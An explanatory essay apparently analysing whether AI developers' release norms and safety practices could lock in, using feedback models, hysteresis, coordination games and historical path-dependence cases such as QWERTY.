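# Can early AI release and safety practices become locked in? Positive feedback, hysteresis and the difficulty of reversal

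## Release norms, safety practices and the claim that they can lock in

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When one of them finishes a model, it has to decide who may use it, how soon, and after what checks. Developers watch one another's decisions, and the expectations they come to share are called release norms. Their safety practices are what they routinely do to find and limit a model's dangers, such as testing it, adding safeguards and protecting it from theft. Several writers on AI worry that choices made in the technology's early years could lock in, meaning that they would persist because switching away from them is difficult or expensive, even where alternatives would work better. Whether this worry is justified for release and safety practices depends on how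 developers' choices affect one another, which ideas about feedback from other fields can help explain.

### The range of release choices

The main thing a developer releases or withholds is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run and modify the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open.

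Four positions on this scale matter most for lock-in. A developer can keep a model for internal use by its own staff, give access to selected partners such as outside testers, offer hosted access to users, or publish open weights for anyone to download. With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers through a web page or an API (an interface for other software), and the weights stay on those servers. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) keeps that term for models whose source code, weights, training data and documentation are all public. Developers of merely downloadable models usually publish the weights and architecture but hold back some of the rest.

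The largest difference on the release scale is between hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. The researcher Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Once the weights are public, copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides.

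A developer can also make a model more open in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first gives trusted partners or the public access through an API, learns what the model can do, perhaps trains it further for safety, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. In the best-known early case of withholding a model, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to publish the full version, which wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". That decision started the debate about publication norms, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a post from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

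A release practice is permissive if it makes models available quickly and widely, with few conditions, and restrictive if it delays, stages or limits release until a model meets stated conditions. This differs from the distinction between open and closed weights, because a developer that keeps a model's weights closed is still permissive if it gives the whole public hosted access as soon as the model works.

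### Frameworks, norms and laws

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before training or release continues. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A framework usually sets a threshold, a test for it and a consequence for reaching it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model's ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for signs of that ability, and a model that has it can't be released until stronger safeguards are ready.

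Frameworks vary more than this outline suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve. All twelve cover deployment safeguards, some kind of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy, and eleven cover protection of the model weights. But only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven include a commitment to test models in a way that draws out their full abilities.

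A safety framework is one company's policy, which is different from a norm or a law. The slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) list norms, policies, institutions and laws as separate parts of AI governance. They differ in who can change them, which matters for lock-in. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, four of them dated between February and May 2026. No single company can repeal a norm, because the norm consists of what other companies expect, but a company can fall short of a norm and the norm may survive. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A law also binds companies that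 haven't agreed to it, and only a legislature can change it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework.

Within a little over two years, publishing a framework went from one company's policy to a shared expectation to a legal duty in California. The practice of publishing is now more firmly established, but the content of the frameworks can still change a good deal because the California law leaves each developer to describe its own approach to thresholds.

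### Positive feedback in a noisy restaurant

In a restaurant with hard walls, people talk quietly early in the evening, when most tables are empty. If somebody laughs, the neighbouring tables raise their voices for a moment, and then the room settles again. Quiet is a stable state, meaning that the room returns to it after a small disturbance. As the tables fill, the background noise grows until people have to speak up to hear one another over the other tables. This is positive feedback, in which a rise in noise causes a further rise. The room ends up loud, and that state is also stable, because a table that lowers its voices can no longer hear its own conversation.

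The room was quiet when the fortieth guest arrived, but when people start to go home and the number falls back to forty, it is still loud because each table is still talking over the rest. With forty guests the room is bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same outside conditions. Which state it is in depends on what happened earlier in the evening, and this dependence on history is called hysteresis. Shrinking the crowd that caused the noise does not end it until far more guests have left. A toast works faster. Everyone stops talking, and the noise drops below the tipping point, the level between the two states above which it would climb again, so the forty guests talk quietly afterward.

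In the AI case, the noise corresponds to how permissive developers are, and the number of guests corresponds to an outside condition such as how intense competition is. A law or a joint agreement might correspond to the toast.

### Three claims in one

The claim that release practices can lock in the way the restaurant example describes combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

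Lock-in requires, among other things, positive feedback, meaning that a permissive release makes later permissive releases more likely, whether by the same developer or by others. Possible mechanisms include competition, safety rules that loosen when a rival releases, the difficulty customers have in switching products, and laws drafted around what companies already do. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that works inside a single organisation. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back, NASA took its return as further evidence that the erosion was tolerable, until the people urging caution had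 to prove that a launch was unsafe. The paper argues that, in AI, every generation of models deployed without catastrophe widens the accepted baseline for the next and makes stricter standards harder to argue for. It relies on three disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which were chosen because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. It acknowledges that such cases show how the process operates, not how often it ends in failure. The cases are therefore decent evidence that the feedback can exist, but very little evidence of how strong it is.

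Positive feedback can cause lock-in only if it is also strong enough to create two stable states. Suppose the diners respond to every rise in noise with a smaller rise. The feedback is still positive and makes the room louder than it would otherwise be, but there is only one noise level for each number of guests, and the room gets quieter as they leave. The noise can get stuck only if, over some range, the diners respond to a rise with a larger one. Similarly, rivalry could make every developer hastier without locking anything in.

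Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of gradual AI catastrophe because they include only feedbacks that reinforce the risks and leave out responses such as strikes, organising and regulation. The same criticism applies to any lock-in argument that counts reinforcing effects but omits the public's reaction to an accident.

The remaining claim is that early events decide which state the system reaches. Even if two stable states exist, early events don't matter when some strong pressure pushes the system into the same state however it started. A band that plays from seven until eight will make the restaurant loud however quietly the first guests spoke. Similarly, if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full in February 2019, today's practices might still look much the same, perhaps because training became so expensive that developers needed paying customers.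 In that case, the decision to hold the model back had no lasting effect on them. Jedlička argues that early choices do matter, and that open-weight releases such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, and closed systems such as GPT-4, are already shaping AI along different lines. This is plausible, but it doesn't show what would have happened if those choices had been different. Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2023 is also ambiguous. Large companies kept their powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on principles of openness released theirs openly. Lasting effects of founding choices would produce this pattern, but so would differences in business interest.

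### Four things that people call lock-in

Definitions of lock-in differ. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence (the influence of earlier events on later outcomes), in which a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that definitions requiring change to be impossible miss some of the central cases, where people in power could change course but never do. At least four different situations underlie this disagreement, and they call for different remedies.

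The simplest form of lock-in is an act that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Publication does not by itself determine how the developer will release later models, so a company can publish one model's weights and withhold those of the next.

A self-sustaining practice is like the loud room with forty guests. The original cause has gone and people have had time to notice, but the practice continues because each participant's behaviour gives the others reason to carry on. The three claims above are only about practices of this kind.

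Slow adjustment looks like lock-in for a while, because companies take months to revise a policy, retrain staff or renegotiate a contract. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework stood for nine months, from May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. Ordinary delays are enough to explain why a policy lasts that long.

Some practices persist because their original causes persist. A developer that keeps its models on its own servers because customers pay for access will continue to do so as long as they pay. This practice isn't locked in, and it would probably change if the money went elsewhere. Such cases are the hardest to distinguish from self-sustaining practices, because competition between frontier developers has never eased for long enough to show what they would do without it. Paz (2025) writes in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that trajectories become difficult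 or impossible to reverse once market dominance, infrastructure or institutional routines have established them. This claim covers several of these situations, since a dominant firm is a cause that is still operating, while a routine may only be slow to change.

The situations can also contribute to one another. Weights that one developer publishes remain available to everyone, so they continue to influence other developers' decisions.

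### Where the concern comes from

The worry about lock-in began with something much larger than release practices. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who founded an organisation to study lock-in, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005 and to MacAskill's later work. The post defines lock-in as a feature of the world, typically a bad element of human culture, staying stable for centuries or longer. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes while it is hot but which may then cool and set. The book calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity", a claim that *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, describes as contentious. Allan Dafoe, in a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a similar fear about competition.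 In a race for advanced AI, all parties become more willing to cut corners on safety, and Dafoe expected the same pressure to erode any other value that gets in the way of winning. In the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that flourish under such competition could lock in bad values.

By 2025 MacAskill had come to prefer the phrase "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. MacAskill's essay describes drastic mechanisms, including AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely and rulers who do not die. It adds that a short period of control can turn into a long one, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty.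 In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced by the lock-in argument in MacAskill's 2022 book. Hanson argues that lock-in needs a single power with stable values to impose its will everywhere. According to Hanson, the only proposed scenario that seems capable of producing such a power is an AI that abruptly outgrows all its rivals, which Hanson thinks unlikely.

Release practices are a much smaller matter, involving companies' decisions over months and years, with no immortal ruler to enforce them. The larger argument therefore gives little direct support to the claim that release practices can lock in, and Hanson's objection does little to weaken that claim. Both arguments are relevant to an older debate about openness. A culture of sharing research and models might become established, or developers might make irrevocable promises to share, and either would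 extend today's habits to far more capable systems. In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" but also advised leading groups to create the ability not to share their science and algorithms later. This advice is sound only if those groups can stop sharing when the time comes.

### Either practice could be the mistake

Cautious release practices could lock in as well as reckless ones, though much of this literature focuses on the reckless ones. If a permissive practice locks in and later models turn out to be very dangerous, developers will go on releasing them within weeks because everyone else does. If a restrictive practice locks in and the dangers turn out to be small, or defences catch up, a few companies and their chosen partners will keep powerful tools to themselves without good reason. The first outcome fails to mitigate risks and the second concentrates power,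 which are the two concerns Solaiman describes as being in tension in release decisions.

Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, that governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early and miss their chance to act if they wait too long. Waiting for better evidence does not solve this problem because, as Barkett and colleagues note, people come to understand a technology's effects only through wide use, and by then it is harder to control. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed.

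An expiry date forces a review, but the reviewers may have poor evidence, because each practice tends to produce results that seem to support it. When developers release models freely, it is easy to mistake each model that causes no disaster for proof that the checks were sufficient, as NASA did with the space shuttle's seals. Developers who hold models back can likewise credit their caution for the absence of harm, though nobody learns whether release would have harmed the public.

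## How positive feedback produces two stable states

Economists who study customs and conventions use a standard kind of model to work out how strong positive feedback must be to create two stable states. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes norms as behaviours that enforce themselves within a group, because people want to follow them when they expect others to. Release norms may or may not work this way, but a small model can show how strongly developers would have to respond to one another for early choices to persist, and how far conditions would then have to change to undo those choices.

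### One cost and one feedback

In a simple model, many equally important developers each follow either a restrictive or a permissive practice, and x is the share that are restrictive, from 0 to 1. A restrictive developer bears a cost, c, such as the sales it loses while a model waits for approval. It also gains more from its restraint when others are restrictive too, perhaps because impatient customers then have fewer alternatives. The model sets this gain equal to x and measures c on the same scale, so the restrictive practice has a net advantage of x − c. If c is 0.5, the advantage is 0.2 when 70% of developers are restrictive, but −0.2 when only 30% are, which makes the permissive practice the better choice. Economists call this a coordination game, a situation with several stable outcomes in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose.

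Real companies don't always pick the option that pays better, because they misjudge the payoffs or care about other things as well. In the model, each developer reconsiders its practice once per period, looks at the current share x, and chooses the restrictive practice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−L(x − c)))

Here exp(y) means e, a constant of about 2.718, raised to the power y. When the two practices pay equally well, so that x = c, the probability is 50%. L measures how strongly developers respond to payoffs. If L is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the payoffs are. If L is 8, a net advantage of 0.1 raises the probability from 50% to 69%. If L is very large, developers almost always choose the practice that pays better.

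*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) derives the same equation for a two-player game, where L is the players' sensitivity to payoffs multiplied by the size of the stakes. A high L could therefore mean that companies calculate carefully, or only that a lot of money depends on the choice.

### Weak and strong feedback

In a large group, the randomness in individual choices averages out, so the share of restrictive developers in the next period equals the probability given by the formula. If L = 2 and c = 0.5, a restrictive share of 90% falls to 69% in the next period, then to 59%, then to 55%, and settles at 50%. It settles there from any other starting point too, so the group's history has no lasting effect.

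The feedback still matters when L = 2. If the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.6, each developer's probability of being restrictive initially falls by five percentage points. The lower share of restrictive developers then makes restraint less attractive to the others, and the share falls from 50% to about 40% in total. Feedback therefore doubles the effect of the higher cost. But when the cost returns to 0.5, the share returns to 50%, as it would under rivalry without lock-in.

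With L = 8 and the same cost of 0.5, the outcome depends on the starting point. A group that starts at 60% restrictive moves to 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%, then settles at about 98%, while a group that starts at 40% moves to 31%, 18%, 7% and 3%, then settles at about 2%. The tipping point between these two stable states is 50%.

Two stable states are possible only when L is above 4. If p is the probability of choosing the restrictive practice, a small rise in x raises p by L × p(1 − p) times as much. The product p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, when p is one half, so this multiplier is at most L/4. When L is below 4, a rise of one percentage point in the share of restrictive developers therefore leads to a further rise of less than one point. Any gap between two groups with different histories then shrinks every period until they reach the same share.

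On a graph with this period's share on the horizontal axis and the next period's on the vertical, the stable shares lie where the response curve crosses the diagonal. Two stable states require three crossings, because a tipping point has to lie between them. A curve that is always less steep than the diagonal can cross it only once, so L has to exceed 4. The cost of restraint must also fall within a middle range, because mutual influence cannot keep developers restrained if that cost is too high.

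### Around the loop

The hysteresis appears when the cost changes slowly and the group has time to settle at each level. With L = 8, the stable shares and the tipping point move like this:

| Cost c | Restrictive state | Tipping point | Permissive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | over 99% | none | none |
| 0.40 | 99% | 29% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 94% | 71% | 1% |
| 0.63 | 88% | 82% | 1% |
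| 0.70 | none | none | under 1% |

Suppose the cost starts at 0.3, where nearly everyone is restrictive, and rises. The restrictive share is still 98% at a cost of 0.5 and 94% at 0.6, but between those two costs the tipping point climbs from 50% to 71%. The practice has become less robust, which someone watching only what developers did would miss. If an outside event turned a quarter of all developers permissive for one period, the group would recover at a cost of 0.5 and collapse at 0.6.

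When the cost reaches about 0.63, the restrictive state and the tipping point meet at a share of 85% and both disappear. This cost is a fold point, the value of an outside condition at which one stable state disappears and the system moves to the other. At higher costs, the group becomes permissive wherever it starts.

The collapse begins slowly and then speeds up. If the cost is 0.64 and 86% of developers are restrictive at the start, that share takes ten periods to fall to 71% but only four more to fall to 3%. Young's review describes the same pattern in social norms, which tend to last for long periods and then shift quickly once enough people have changed. For the first few periods, a practice that is about to collapse can be hard to distinguish from one that is adjusting gradually.

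When the cost falls again, the group stays permissive at 0.6 and 0.5, although it was almost entirely restrictive at these costs on the way up. Even at 0.4, only 6% of developers are restrictive. At about 0.37, the permissive state meets the tipping point at a restrictive share of 15%. Below that cost, the permissive state disappears and the restrictive share climbs to 99%. Between 0.37 and 0.63, predicting what developers do requires knowing both the cost and whether it entered this range from above or below.

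The positions of the fold points follow from turning the equation around. For any share x there is exactly one cost at which that share would hold steady:

c = x − ln(x / (1 − x)) / L

where ln is the natural logarithm. If L is above 4, this cost falls as x rises from zero, then rises, then falls again, so a graph of the steady shares against cost bends back on itself in an S shape. The bends are the folds. They lie where x(1 − x) = 1/L, which gives

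x = 1/2 ± 1/2 × √(1 − 4/L)

With L = 8, these shares are about 0.15 and 0.85, and the formula for c then gives 0.37 and 0.63. If L is below 4, the number under the square root is negative, so there are no folds. Romero reaches the same expression for two players.

The width of the loop depends heavily on L. When L = 5, just above the threshold, the folds are at about 0.47 and 0.53, so modest changes in cost would move the group from one state to the other and back. When L = 16, the folds are at 0.23 and 0.77. Evidence that developers influence one another strongly enough to produce two stable states would therefore not establish that early choices matter much. That also depends on how wide the range between the folds is compared with ordinary variation in costs. The value L = 8 makes the loop easy to see and is not an estimate for AI companies.

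A group stuck in the permissive state has two ways out. If the cost falls below 0.37, even briefly, the group becomes restrictive and stays that way when the cost returns to 0.5. Alternatively, enough developers can become restrictive together to push the restrictive share past the tipping point. A lower cost reduces the number needed. At a cost of 0.5, half of all developers would have to change at once, but at 0.4 a little under 30% would be enough.

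### When restraint needs everyone

In the model so far, each additional restrictive developer makes restraint a little more worthwhile. Some safety practices may instead depend on every developer following them. If one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, for example, the others may achieve very little by withholding similar weights. Romero's paper covers an extreme version of this, a game in which players get the benefit of high effort only if everyone in the group makes the effort.

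The responsiveness needed for hysteresis falls from 4 with two players to about 3.05 with five, and approaches e, or 2.72, in very large groups. But the costs at which the folds occur also fall as the group grows. With L = 8 again and five developers, Romero's equation puts the folds at about 0.45 and 0.06, so the restrictive practice collapses at a lower cost than before and returns only when the cost is close to zero. With ten developers, the lower fold is at −0.07. A negative cost means that restraint brings a direct gain even if nobody else joins in, so removing every cost of the practice would not be enough to restore it, and somebody would have to pay developers to follow it.

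*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models workers whose ability to handle unfamiliar problems grows with practice and decays without it. AI assistance can replace that practice. In the paper's worked example, the state in which workers keep this ability disappears once AI use exceeds about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the ability then decays far enough, cutting AI use to zero does not restore it, and workers need deliberate retraining.

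This result depends on Battu's assumption that rebuilding lost skills has increasing returns, meaning that people with more ability gain more from each hour of practice, for instance because they still have mentors and working routines. Under the opposite assumption, that practice helps most when ability is low, skills recover smoothly. Battu's subject is very different from release practices, but the same caution applies to them. Anyone can produce a tipping point in a model by assuming strong enough feedback, so the strength of the feedback needs evidence.

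### How chance moves a small group

With only a handful of frontier developers, unexpected choices by individual developers don't average out. Two papers from 1993 started the modern study of how such deviations affect a group. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyses a finite group in which successful strategies spread, but some players may depart from the pattern in any period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players know only part of what others have done, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, enough players eventually deviate at the same time to push the group past its tipping point.

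Over a very long time, the group moves back and forth between conventions. Young proved that as mistakes become very rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one of them, called the stochastically stable convention. In simple cases, this is the convention that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

A group of twenty developers with L = 8 and a cost of 0.6 illustrates the difference. In the restrictive state, each developer has about a 6% chance of deviating in any period, and the group passes the tipping point if six deviate in the same period. This happens about once in 860 periods. In the permissive state, each developer deviates less than 1% of the time, and fifteen would have to deviate together to tip the group back, which will effectively never happen. The restrictive state is therefore fragile at a cost of 0.6, even though that cost is still some way from the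 fold point.

The more durable convention may not be the better one, even for developers. If every developer is restrictive, each gets a payoff of 1 minus the cost, which is better than the permissive outcome whenever the cost is below 1. But chance makes the restrictive state more durable only when the cost is below 0.5, because above that level a developer does badly by being restrictive in a divided industry. These payoffs cover only developers, so neither state has to be good for anyone else.

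A convention lasts much longer in a large group of developers than in a small one. Suppose each developer deviates with probability 0.1 per period, independently of the others, and the group tips if at least half deviate in the same period. In a group of six, three or more deviate in 1.59% of periods, so the group tips about once in 63 periods. A group of twenty needs ten deviations and tips about once in 140,000 periods.

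If developers reconsider their practices every four months, chance alone would tip a group of six from one stable state to the other about once in 21 years, and a group of twenty about once in 47,000 years. Early choices would be effectively permanent in the group of twenty, but an industry with six leaders could reverse them by chance within a working lifetime, or return to a practice it had abandoned.

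The figure of 63 periods is very sensitive to the assumptions. If four of the six have to deviate instead of three, the wait grows to nearly 800 periods. If each developer deviates with probability 0.02, which is about the rate in the model when L = 8 and the cost is 0.5, the six tip about once in 6,500 periods. In each case, though, a practice shared by a few companies is far easier to upset by accident than one shared by many with the same deviation rate.

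### Correlated choices and dominant firms

All these waiting times assume that developers deviate independently. But frontier developers read the same news, hire from the same pool of researchers and answer to some of the same governments, so a single event could change several companies' minds at once. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) makes a related objection.

*Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that Young's method can give unrealistic results in games where players can act as a group.

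Suppose instead that in one period out of ten, a shared event gives every developer a 55% chance of deviating, and that in the other nine the chance is 5%. Each developer still deviates in 10% of periods on average. But the group of twenty now tips about once in 13 periods instead of once in 140,000, and the group of six also tips about once in 13. Having many developers protects a convention only against independent deviations. If most of the pressure on developers comes from shared events, the number of developers is a poor guide to how durable their practices are.

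A dominant firm can make a convention either weaker or stronger. Suppose one of the six developers has 40% of the influence on what the others expect, the other five have 12% each, and the group tips when developers with at least half of the influence deviate. The leader and any one follower are now enough to tip the group, so it tips about once in 24 periods instead of once in 63. But if the leader never deviates, all five followers must deviate at once, which happens about once in 100,000 periods.

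*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2011) reaches the optimistic half of this conclusion in a model where successive generations learn from imperfect information about the past. Prominent people, whose actions later generations can see, can change expectations and overturn a norm of low cooperation. Young is more doubtful that they will want to, because well-connected people have a lot to lose if the attempt fails, and so those most able to change a norm may be among the least willing. Duelling, for example, lasted as long as it did partly because the upper classes practised it. A leading AI company that tried a stricter release practice alone would face a similar risk, since it could lose its lead before anyone followed.

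### Getting stuck without feedback

A company can also get stuck without any influence from other companies. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, examined a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm enters only when the price rises above one trigger and leaves only when the price falls below a second, lower trigger. Between the two triggers, it keeps doing what it was already doing.

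The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to have a team that tests models before release. Say the team costs 10 a year to run, 20 to set up and 10 to close down, and the interest rate is 5%. Annual interest is then 1 on the set-up cost and 0.5 on the closing cost. Even if the future were certain, the developer would create the team only if its work were worth more than 11 a year, and would close it only if that value fell below 9.5. Dixit found that uncertainty raises the entry trigger and lowers the exit trigger. The gap can be considerable even when the sunk costs (those the firm cannot recover) are small.

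The gap widens because waiting has value. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, compares investments to financial options, which give their holder the right to act later. A developer that closes its testing team can't use it if conditions later improve, unless it pays the set-up cost again. A developer without a team has a reason to wait to see whether the need for one lasts.

If many companies behave like this, the industry will show hysteresis even though no company responds to the others. A loop in the historical record therefore doesn't prove that there is feedback between developers. A better test is how a new company behaves. It has no old investments to protect, so under Dixit's account it should choose whatever suits current conditions. If feedback is responsible, it should tend to copy the established practice, because the other developers' choices affect its payoffs too.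 The remedies also differ, since a joint agreement can move a group past its tipping point but doesn't lower the cost of setting up a testing team.

The strength of this effect varies, and sunk costs can even have the opposite one. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that the range of inaction tends to widen as sunk costs grow, while the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty the firm faces. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) considers research projects with unpredictable results, which a firm may abandon quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects to make a profit. A company might therefore keep its testing facilities for years but drop a speculative safety research project within months, even if both were expensive to start.

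### What the model leaves out

The developers in the model are all alike, except in the example of the dominant firm. Real developers differ in their finances, customers and beliefs about risk. Some may gain from restraint whatever their rivals do, and others may lose from it even if everyone joins. Developers at these extremes respond little to the share x, so the more of them there are, the weaker the feedback is across the industry. Enough variety could remove the second stable state, even if a few companies between the extremes responded strongly to one another.

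The developers also react only to the present. Romero's version explicitly assumes that when the cost changes slightly, players move to the nearest equilibrium instead of reconsidering the whole game. Young defends similar short-sightedness as a reasonable starting point for large populations, where one person can rarely change the overall pattern. The assumption is harder to defend for six companies. Each is a sixth of the industry, employs people to anticipate its competitors, and may adopt a practice at a loss because it expects others to follow.

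Foresight can reduce the influence of history. In the published version of their model, Acemoglu and Jackson (2015) find that when people are sufficiently backward-looking, history completely determines whether cooperation is high or low. In more forward-looking societies, cooperation tends to decline when it is high and recover when it is low. But foresight can also undermine a restrictive practice, because a company that expects restraint to collapse has a reason to abandon it early.

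The cost of restraint, c, changes while developers are still adjusting to it. As models become more capable, delaying one may mean giving up more revenue, which raises c. Models may also become more dangerous, so an accident would do more harm to the company responsible, which lowers c. A steady drift in either direction eventually reaches a fold point. Suppose the industry is in the permissive state with c at 0.5, and c falls by 0.02 a year. Developers would remain permissive for nearly seven years, until c reached the fold at 0.37, and then change quickly. Whether this counts as lock-in or only as a long delay depends on how much harm could occur in those seven years.

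The cost of effort may also depend on which practice the group follows. Romero notes that if coordinating on high effort raises this cost and coordinating on low effort lowers it, the group can cycle between the two states. For AI developers, this could happen if a long period of restraint made a fast release more and more profitable, and a long period of haste led to accidents that made restraint attractive again. Each practice would then look entrenched for a while before giving way to the other.

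## Evidence that markets and groups get stuck

Economists have looked for lock-in in the history of technologies and in laboratory games. The historical cases had real stakes, but each happened only once, so nobody can be sure what a different start would have led to. In the laboratory, economists can give similar groups different histories and see whether the groups still differ afterwards. This allows cleaner comparisons, but the players are mostly students competing for small sums.

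### How luck can decide a market

The standard model of a market in which chance determines the winner comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The paper has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's commentary on it, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Page writes that economists before Arthur generally assumed that markets chose the best technology, and that the paper showed this holds only under certain conditions.

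In the model, technologies A and B do the same job. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose a technology and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn to build it better.

Suppose users choose between technologies A and B. Each user gains 4 from choosing their favourite, plus 0.5 for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. If 10 people have adopted A and 6 have adopted B, a newcomer who favours B gets 7 from B and 5 from A, so they choose B. Once A leads by 8 adopters, its larger following is worth 4 more than B's, which cancels a newcomer's preference for B. If ties go to the leader, everyone chooses A from then on, and each choice widens the gap.

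Until one technology is 8 adoptions ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to move the difference between the two one step up or down. A random walk like this takes n² steps on average to get n steps from its start, so the market locks in after an average of 64 adoptions. Half of these markets lock in by the 48th adoption, and about one in ten takes more than 128.

The wait grows quickly as the feedback weakens. If each earlier adopter adds 0.25, the lead has to reach 16, which takes 256 adoptions on average. At 0.1 per adopter, the lead has to reach 40, which takes an average of 1,600. Weak feedback can therefore lock in a market with millions of customers, but not an industry with six developers, who could never produce a lead of even 8. A lead of 2 would be enough among six developers only if each earlier adopter added 2, half of what a developer gains from its own favourite practice.

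The strength of preferences also affects the odds. If B's supporters gain only 2 from their favourite, they switch to A when it is 4 ahead, while A's supporters don't switch to B until it is 8 ahead. A then wins two times in three, but B can still win.

All this depends on a technology becoming more attractive as it becomes more popular. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, compares this with the opposite case. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best dam sites first. When both technologies are like this, newcomers choose whichever is behind, and the two end up sharing the market equally regardless of the order in which users arrived. Two technologies can also share the market if the gains from popularity eventually level off.

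Once a market is locked in, small subsidies have no effect. When A is 20 ahead, even someone who favours B needs a payment of 6 to choose it, and when A is 100 ahead they need 46. Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the leading technology instead.

The model leaves out several things that could save a market from lock-in. Its users cannot wait to see which technology does better, and nobody owns either technology or has a reason to promote it. Users also ignore what later users will do, but Arthur found that lock-in can become more likely when they form rational expectations about later choices, since people who expect A to win have a reason to adopt it early.

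### The QWERTY dispute

The economist Paul David made lock-in famous in 1985 with the example of the typewriter keyboard. Many early typewriters had their keys in alphabetical order, and the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that this arrangement made the typing bars jam. He rearranged the letters into the QWERTY layout so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. Typewriters of that design soon went out of use, but people kept using the layout.

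Puffert, in a survey of path dependence, summarises David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard keyboard. Typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, won only a small following, even though experiments seemed to show it was much more efficient.

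David thought this kind of lock-in had three causes. First, the parts of a system have to fit one another, as typists' training has to fit the machines. Second, a shared method becomes more useful as more people use it. Third, people can't easily recover what they have invested, in this case the hours spent learning to type.

Arthur's 1983 paper repeated a report that Dvorak was 35 percent faster. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The experiments they trusted implied that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, later estimated that QWERTY was about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives.

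In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis turned to the theory and divided path dependence into three degrees:

- **First degree:** history picks one of several options, but the choice has no effect on efficiency. Driving on the left or the right is an example.
- **Second degree:** the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this in time, or switching would cost more than it gained.
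- **Third degree:** people could have known about a better outcome and reached it at a cost worth paying, but they did not.

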